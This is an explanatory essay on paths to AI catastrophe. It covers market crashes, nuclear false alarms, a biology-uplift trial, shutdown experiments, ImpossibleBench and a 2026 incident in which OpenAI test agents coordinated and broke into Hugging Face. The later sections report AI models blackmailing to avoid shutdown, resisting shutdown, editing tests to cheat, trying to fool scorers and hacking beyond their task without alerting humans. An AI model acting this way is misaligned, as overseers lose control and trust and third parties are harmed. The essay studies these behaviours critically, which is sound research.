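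A short record without a catastrophe is weak evidence even against very high risks. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 50% in each of the four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the world would still have had about a 6% chance of avoiding one. The record is even less informative about future systems, because the risk may change as they become more capable. Inquiries also could not document an extinction, because nobody would survive to hold them.

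None of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. Four years without one is what we would expect if the yearly risk were one in a million. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power face a similar difficulty, which they address partly by studying near misses and failures of individual parts. For AI, the nearest equivalents are experiments with agents and cases of agents breaking into real companies' systems.

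## How weak AI could contribute to a catastrophe

Most of the harm that audits and inquiries have uncovered fell on one person or one family at a time. But weak systems could do much wider damage, and a disaster on the scale Bostrom describes may not require a machine as powerful as the one he imagines. The damage from a failure depends on what a system is connected to as well as how capable it is, and people have connected very simple programs to stock markets and nuclear command posts.

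AI systems far short of superintelligence could contribute to a catastrophe slowly, by adding to many other harms, or suddenly, through one bad failure or one malicious user. The evidence includes events that did damage, near misses, and scenarios and experiments that only model a disaster.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could ruin humanity's future. *Decisive risk* is the risk of one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by the kind of superintelligence Bostrom describes. *Accumulative risk* is the risk that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

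Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. The scenario leads to collapse roughly as follows.

1. Fake videos and personalised propaganda pollute the news so badly that people can no longer agree on basic facts.
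2. Criminals hijack badly protected household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks.
3. Governments watch their citizens more closely. People resist, governments respond with more surveillance, and trust in institutions declines.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and automated trading has made markets unstable.
5. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents at once.
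6. The blackouts bring down the markets, and the losses lead to riots.
7. Distrust gets in the way of restoring order, while AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes in the chaos.
8. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The first four steps matter mostly because they weaken what would normally limit the harm from a blackout, such as public trust and a stable economy. None of the AI systems in the story is superintelligent or tries to take control, though some are general-purpose assistants and agents rather than weak AI.

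Societies repair damage, so harms don't automatically accumulate. For example, if AI added 10 units of damage a year and society repaired half of the existing damage each year, the total would level off at 20 units. If society repaired only a tenth each year, the total would level off at 100, even though AI was doing no more harm than before. Kasirzadeh's scenario is most worrying when AI damages the institutions that make these repairs, because each harm then makes the next one harder to undo. A biased hiring tool may be a serious injustice without weakening society's ability to repair damage, and Kasirzadeh says that not all social risks have existential implications.

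Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that today's world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads fast but poor evidence that it would be permanent, since the same connections helped countries to develop and distribute vaccines, and most economies recovered within a few years. Her scenario also depends heavily on its trigger. In theory, a modest shock could cause a sufficiently weakened society to collapse, but she uses simultaneous blackouts on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy one.

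Several of the early steps have already happened on a smaller scale, but the complete path has been modelled only in words. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to test it with simulations and identify early warning signs. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI to address decisive risk. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system.

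### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets also provide the best-documented case of automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. On 6 May 2010, American share indices were already down more than 4% amid worries about European debt. They then fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly, according to the CFTC and SEC's official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

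The flash crash started in E-Minis, contracts for betting on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) and *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* (FOW) quote the official sequence of events.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
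| 2:41 to 2:44 | Selling by the program, high-frequency traders and others pushes the price down by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy are below 1% of their level at the start of the day, and the exchange's automatic safeguard stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
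| 3:08 | The E-Mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The selling program followed a very simple rule, which was to sell at a target rate of 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. This would have made sense if high volume had meant plenty of buyers, but high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) were rapidly passing the same contracts back and forth. Their trades increased the volume, and the program responded by selling more (CNNMoney, 2010).

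A simplified calculation shows how such a loop can grow out of control. Suppose every contract the program sells leads to *m* trades as other computers pass it on. Selling 9% of one minute's volume then adds 0.09 × *m* times that volume to the next minute. If *m* is 5, the factor is 0.45 and the effect soon dies away, but if *m* is more than about 11, the factor is above 1 and the selling grows every minute, even though nobody has decided to sell more than the original 75,000 contracts.

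The program wasn't the only cause. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the two regulators, said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit" and that the markets had been nervous all day. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last available contracts at each price before slower traders could react. The E-Mini fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose by 6.4% in the next 23. Meanwhile, the disruption spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

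This danger has therefore already been observed, even though hardly any of the software involved counts as AI. No person could have understood what was happening during the worst 14 seconds, let alone stopped it. However, the damage was small by the standards of a catastrophe. Kirilenko and colleagues think that such crashes temporarily shake some people's confidence but probably have little effect on how well markets work. The exchange could stop all trading in the contract at once, and the exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. Few other systems are so easy to pause and correct afterwards; a missile launch, for example, cannot be cancelled the next day.

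### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. Eight minutes later NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, concluded that an attack was under way, according to the National Security Archive. American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and an emergency command aircraft took off (Kimball, Arms Control Association, 2019).

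The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that the missiles were simulated. A technician had mistakenly put a training tape of a large Soviet attack into a NORAD computer, and the system sent the simulation through the American nuclear command network as if it were real. Officials doubted the warning from the beginning because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. Radar stations also helped them see the error by reporting that they could see nothing.

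Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* show that worn-out computer chips caused more false alarms of an attack in 1980. On 6 June, some bomber crews started their engines, according to a White House memorandum from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*. In another memorandum, quoted by Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that automated systems "may generate ambiguous or misleading indications" of an attack. Brown added that there was no chance of anyone taking an irreversible step because of ambiguous computer information.

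If he was right, these alarms did not come close to causing a nuclear war. But the checks that worked in 1979 might not work as well in a crisis. Suppose that a warning system never misses an attack but raises one false alarm a year, and that in calm times the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. When the alarm sounds, the chance that missiles are really coming is about 0.1%. Now suppose that relations are so bad that officials put the chance of an attack this week at 5%. The chance of a false alarm that week is still about 2%, so if the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is about 73%. If separate radars that would miss a real attack only once in 100 times show nothing, that chance drops to about 3%.

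These numbers are invented, but they show why a second, independent source of information is valuable. An AI system that combined satellite and radar data into a single assessment could remove that check. The officer in charge would still make the decision, but might have only minutes to think and nothing to compare the assessment with.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Neither commitment included Russia, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether any country was keeping its word. Keeping a human in charge also doesn't prevent a country from using AI to sort the information that reaches that person.

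The false alarms were near misses involving automation, but not AI in the modern sense, so any additional danger from AI has to be inferred from how people and machines failed then. AI could also reduce the danger, for example by detecting that the data looked like a training exercise.

Even a full nuclear war might not be existential. Breakthrough Journal describes a 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, that ruled out extinction by nuclear weapons because there are too few usable warheads. The war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. The journal sensibly concludes that extinction is the wrong standard for judging whether AI is safe.

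### Help with making a dangerous virus

People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately. The most common fear is that a language model might teach someone with little training to make a biological weapon. Models do very well on written biology tests, and some outperform experts, but laboratory work also takes practical skills that are difficult to learn from text.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Each person worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading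 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who was in which group.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

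So few people succeeded that the trial can't show that the models were useless. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the rate with them could be between about 1.6% and 17%. The result is therefore compatible with models making a beginner much less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without models and 40% with them. At the low success rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

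Other results suggest that the models helped a little. At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the group with models got that far. In growing cells, one of the central tasks, 69% of the group with models succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, although a gap that size could be due to chance. When the researchers combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

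A small improvement could matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how many people would try and how likely they were to succeed without help. Suppose 1,000 people a year tried to cause a pandemic and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. They would cause about one pandemic a century. If AI made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, they would cause one about every 70 years, and at 2.6 times as likely, one about every 38 years. Nobody knows the real numbers, and AI might also change how many people try.

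The trial tested only part of what such an attack would require. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain materials secretly or join the steps into one project, so their task was easier than a real attack. But they were all beginners, and a trained biologist might get much more out of a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models will improve and people will get better at using them. The models in the trial are also about a year older than GPT-6 Astra.

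Developers have been more cautious than the trial alone would justify. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with additional safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with a product two months later. These decisions were reasonable responses to uncertainty about what the models could do, but they don't show that the models gave anyone the ability to make such weapons.

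### AI as an amplifier

Market crashes, false missile warnings and attempts by terrorists to get biological weapons were all possible before chatbots existed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI mostly amplifies instabilities that society already has. They accept that terrorists will probably find some use for language models, but say that this doesn't make bioterrorism an AI risk, any more than terrorists' use of the internet makes it an internet risk.

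Narayanan and Kapoor think their view resembles accumulative risk but differs in two ways. Kasirzadeh's scenario relies largely on attackers, whereas they worry about people and companies using AI to pursue ordinary interests, and they think the resulting harms are unlikely to be existential. One example from their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, is that people who get their news from chatbots click through to newspapers much less often, which speeds up the decline of journalism. This harm involves no criminals, and its full effect may not be visible for years.

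Narayanan and Kapoor propose *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Defenders would prepare for trouble from any source and limit the damage when it comes. Governments could guard against bioweapons by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and by tracking dangerous materials. They could guard against cyberattacks by helping hospitals and power companies find and repair weaknesses. The five-second trading pause in 2010 is an example of resilience, because it worked even though no one knew why prices were falling.

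This approach has a respectable record in computer security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that when the internet allowed malicious programs to spread by themselves, the solution was better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported faults. Tools that find security holes far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have benefited greatly from them.

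The journalist Derek Thompson argues that AI is an abnormal technology whose new abilities can surprise even its developers, and that governments may therefore need to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in an essay that restrictions on models are brittle, because the methods for building AI are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, restrictions delay access to dangerous abilities by a few months, which could still be valuable if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

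Resilience is harder to rely on when the adversary is very capable. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker needn't go through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended. In AISI's test, which was easier than a real attack, GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins were cheap enough for an attacker to try thousands of targets. If each of 1,000 hospitals had a 99% chance of keeping an attacker out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would succeed would be about 1 in 23,000.

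But a break-in at one hospital is not a catastrophe. At the same odds, about ten of the 1,000 hospitals would fail, and the other 990 could take their patients. If they all run the same software, however, a single fault could shut down hundreds of them on the same day. Resilience against a capable attacker therefore depends less on keeping everyone out than on preventing organisations from all failing together and giving them a way to work when computers are down.

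Narayanan and Kapoor also provide the best evidence that governments may not do any of this. In 2019 an international panel warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries only $1 to $2 per person a year. At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation. They recommend that governments get better at ordinary policymaking, which is sound advice, but governments have ignored it before. Enforcing strict limits on AI would also require competent governments, so this weakness does not by itself favour Thompson's approach.

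Some measures that make society more resilient could also make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wide access to powerful models, including ones that anyone can download, so that defenders everywhere can use them and no company or government has too much power. They admit that if superintelligence is possible, such openness might help release one that nobody could contain. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Changing course would be difficult with downloadable models, because a developer can't recall the copies.

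## Experiments and incidents with AI agents that act against instructions

In most of the harms described so far, the software did roughly what people told it to do. The mutual fund's program sold contracts, and Grok made the pictures users requested. Bostrom's argument is about machines that pursue a goal in ways their makers never wanted. Simple AI systems already did this a decade ago, and recent experiments show that language models do it too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company. People who fear superintelligence and people who think the fear is overblown both cite the recent cases.

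### Experiments on shutdown

In the best-known test, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and would shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts this as evidence that some models resist shutdown in some situations. But the researchers had put both the threat of shutdown and the means of blackmail in a small set of emails, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would behave in an ordinary office.

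Thorstad looks more closely at a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which he considers the most comprehensive. They gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95% of runs.

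Those rates are less alarming than they look, because the researchers had told the models to solve the problems and had given them no reason to accept an interruption. When the instructions said to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the researchers added that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when they said that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

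Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
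| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of the runs in the top row, but it did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93%, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to save work first. Some failures in the second row were misunderstandings, in which the model did nothing as a way to accept shutdown. In 89% of the failures in that row, the model's written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

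With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, 500 for each model. The true failure rate could still be about 0.3% given no failures in 1,000 runs, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million. The team says resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a different setting.

Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive. In the comments on the post, one reader objected that a model may work out that avoiding shutdown would help it finish a task and still obey an explicit order to allow shutdown. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing the narrow claim that a model avoids shutdown because it would stop its current task from the general claim that training has made the model seek to preserve itself whenever it can. He thought the narrow claim was enough to explain the results.

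The commenter is right that Bostrom's argument doesn't need the general claim, because his pi-calculating machine values survival only as a means to its goal. The perfect compliance in the last row is evidence that the models don't value survival for its own sake, but it isn't evidence against Bostrom, since a model that has finished its task has nothing left to protect. The researcher is also right that resistance is not much of a danger so far if a clearer instruction makes it disappear.

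### Cheating on tasks with no honest solution

Unclear instructions are a less convincing explanation for the results of Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*. They took standard programming tasks, which come with tests that check the program's answers, and altered the tests to contradict the written description of the task. If a program should return 2, for example, an altered test might accept only 3. They instructed models to follow the description when the two conflicted, so a model could pass only by cheating, and the share of tasks it passed measured how often it did so.

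When the tests contained one wrong answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from large software projects but on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests after the researchers had told them not to. Others wrote programs that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

The researchers then varied the wording of the instructions on puzzles whose tests contradicted each other. The loosest version told models to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so GPT-5's 92% cheating rate on these puzzles partly reflects an instruction it could not fully obey. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers removed the demand to pass the tests. The strictest version, which told models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, reduced cheating to 1% in GPT-5 and 33% in o3. The wording did not significantly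 affect how well models did on the original, solvable puzzles.

Strict instructions worked much less well on the large software projects, where GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests. The instructions were clear, but the set-up undermined them by reporting each failure to the model and sending it back to try again. When Zhong and colleagues let models end the task by flagging it for a human, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% in GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% in o3. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Much of the cheating seems to come from pressure to produce a result, though 9% is still a lot for a model that could have asked for help.

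### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents involved in the attack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another.

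The incidents began in May, according to OpenAI's technical report, when an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach and tried to get onto the internet. A few days later, another agent, which was missing a database file, left a note asking other agents to share the file. Others found the note and added their own, creating a shared message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. An internal team saw agents using the board in late May. In late June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call decided it did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal system. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, before incident managers understood that the agents were communicating.

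The agents built a new board the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. It is based on six days of study at OpenAI by two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks they could not solve in the intended way, and within hours they found another way to get the answers. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

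Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold information about how the scorer worked. On 11 July agents broke into its live systems, and about 700 took part in the attack. They gained access to some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. Most agents stopped running early the next day, probably because something at OpenAI shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

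The agents were trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. OpenAI's scoring never checked how an agent got its answer, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

#### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Wijk and colleagues looked for motives in the reasoning that agents wrote out as they worked. They used an AI system to classify this text for 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, 66 as seeking logins or shared computing resources, and 21 as trying to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the labels in detail.

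The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for carrying on. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did. Some saw no way to reach anyone but didn't look for one.

A few agents showed restraint. One refused to join what it called malicious activity. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulation. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked small parts of their own records, but they did so to test a way to deceive the automated scorer. The investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving people.

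They warn that their methods may have missed things. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no chance to run the prototype themselves.

The attack was unusual mainly in its scale. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Because this is a collection of known cases, it can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen.

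### Convergence or bad engineering?

The essayist Venkatesh Rao describes two extreme accounts of the attack. In one, machines founded a primitive civilisation, with institutions and members who sacrificed themselves for it. In the other, a careless company ran a dangerous test in a badly secured environment. Milder versions of both accounts deserve to be taken seriously.

On the first reading, the attack was an example of instrumental convergence in systems far less capable than a superintelligence. Internet access, logins, computing resources and allies would help with almost any task, so agents with hundreds of different tasks sought them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence.

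*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, offers a second reading. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined "normal accident" for failures that complicated, tightly connected systems eventually produce without anyone intending them. On this view, OpenAI gave impossible tasks to agents trained in hacking, turned off safeguards, left gaps in the agents' containment and ignored the alarms.

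The strongest evidence for the second reading comes from the tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. With better tasks, the board and the attack might never have happened. OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to break into its infrastructure during these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get.

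The events in May are better evidence for convergence. An agent tried to get onto the internet even though its task was filling in a spreadsheet, which has nothing to do with hacking. But Bostrom's claim is about agents with very different *final* goals, and these agents were all trying to score well on a task, so it is less surprising that many of them sought the same means.

Misunderstanding can't explain much of the attack, since so many agents wrote that they were exceeding their task. This is an important difference from the shutdown experiments. But we still can't tell which of the two readings is right, because an agent could knowingly break a rule either after working out that this would help or out of a habit acquired in training.

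OpenAI found evidence of such a habit. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software that it could try out but not inspect. It got hold of the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. During one of its training runs, the prototype probed beyond the permitted limits increasingly often. Supporters of the second reading can call this a training fault, but supporters of the first can answer that this is how convergence would come about, because training rewards whatever works and gaining access to more resources often works.

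The agents' willingness to help one another is also ambiguous. Several ended their own runs to give the others information, which is evidence against a drive to survive at all costs. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty, or might avoid harming other agents in general. Training may be a more ordinary explanation, since an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings.

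The readings overlap because they partly answer different questions. Weak containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Broken tasks explain why so many tried at once, but not why they didn't just report that the tasks were impossible. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the attack as much a failure of alignment (the match between what models do and what their makers want) as of security, which seems right. The practical disagreement is over whether better tasks and stronger containment would be enough to prevent similar incidents. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security alone will not prevent them as agents become more capable.

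### A test that could separate the two readings

A useful experiment would put agents in a sealed copy of a real network, give them a tempting but forbidden way to get more access, and change one condition at a time. We would expect different results under each reading.

| What the researchers change | If convergence is the main cause | If bad tasks and training are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
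| Every task has an honest solution, but breaking in is quicker | Many agents still break in | Break-ins nearly stop |
| Agents have very different goals, unrelated to hacking or to scores | They seek the same kinds of access | They rarely seek it |
| The forbidden access is plainly useless for the task | They leave it alone | Those with the habit still probe |
| Developers remove rewards for rule-breaking from training | Capable agents rediscover it | It largely disappears |

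Researchers should count attempted break-ins rather than successful ones, because stronger security would reduce successes under either reading. They should also vary how clearly the instructions forbid the access and whether agents can call a human, since both made a large difference to cheating in *ImpossibleBench*.

*SchemeArena* (2026) already applies part of this method to scheming, which roughly means pursuing hidden aims against the user's wishes. It varies the conditions separately and distinguishes scheming unprompted from being able to scheme with guidance. It also checks whether reasoning about scheming leads to action. But the agents don't act on real systems, because another language model makes up their tools' responses.

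The last row of the table is the hardest to test, because outsiders can't retrain a company's model. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. For the prototype, investigators would depend on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI has stopped running the model and restricted access to the copies.

### From today's agents to superintelligence

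Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will too. He argues that getting from this evidence to a catastrophe also requires showing that they would resist when their actions were about to destroy humanity. That doesn't follow from the evidence, since many goals would be much harder to achieve after such a catastrophe. He adds that Schlatter's study used a single task in which resistance hurt nobody, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models.

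He wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. His point about harmless tasks is weaker now, since hundreds of agents knowingly harmed a real company. His main point still holds, because stealing code to pass a test is far less extreme than accepting the end of humanity, and the investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done anything worse. The agent that balked at an unwanted email suggests that some had limits, but one case is not enough to show how firm those limits were.

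The experiments also show no clear trend. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on the large software projects. Within Anthropic's range, however, the newer and more capable models cheated less than an older one. Extended to superintelligence, the first pattern would predict disaster and the second a well-behaved machine. Neither extension is justified, because greater ability increases cheating, better training reduces it, and nobody knows which will grow faster.

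Large groups of agents may be dangerous well before that question is answered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has claimed that agent swarms might take over the entire internet. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject the case for existential risk, write in *AI as Normal Technology* that this claim is somewhat exaggerated but deserves study, because the internet was already vulnerable to failures that spread from one system to another.

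More capable systems may also be harder to learn from. Investigators could reconstruct the motives of the Hugging Face attackers only because the agents wrote their plans in readable words and hardly tried to hide them from people. The work still took three experts, about $400,000 worth of computing and the help of a model that had taken part. If a system kept its plans out of its written reasoning, investigators would have only its actions to study. If it also recognised tests as well as Gemini seemed to, it might do nothing suspicious while anyone was watching.

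## How experts and the public rate the two kinds of risk

Nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence, so people who want to know how likely one is to end humanity usually ask experts. The figure quoted most often, 5%, comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. More of the researchers surveyed worry about nearer harms, such as fake videos, than about a powerful machine with the wrong goals.

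### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers how likely they thought "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species was. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 1,321 answers to this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of these researchers answered 19% or more. The question sets no deadline and also covers futures in which people survive without power, though the result is often shortened to "a 5% chance of extinction".

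AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The fullest news account is Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in Hungarian. The median had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only to 18.3%. The median can double without a large change in opinion because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If 52% of them say 5% or less and 48% say 10% or more, the median is 5%, and a few people changing their answers can raise it to 10%.

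The spread of answers in the 2024 survey matters more than the midpoint. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is nearly right on the question of extinction.

The researchers agreed much more about nearer dangers. AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and Portfolio gives these results:

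| Scenario | Researchers who saw substantial or extreme cause for concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, rulers use AI to control people, or inequality grows | 69 to 72% for each |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |

A rating of concern reflects both how likely something is and how bad it would be. Fake videos are already common, so researchers can rate deepfakes as a greater concern than extinction without thinking they are worse.

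*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one scale for both kinds of risk. It was a Delphi study, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and revise their answers. The 272 participants judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to lead to catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. With sensible, affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks but also inequality and unemployment, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

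"Catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly what American government agencies assume, the financial threshold is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths. Hardly any of these catastrophes would be existential. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers also warn against combining the 18 figures. Treating them as independent 10% risks would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but one disaster could count under several categories.

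### How wording and selection change the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts gave another 661 researchers a different version of the extinction question, which asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcomes. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the other version, and the mean was 19.4%.

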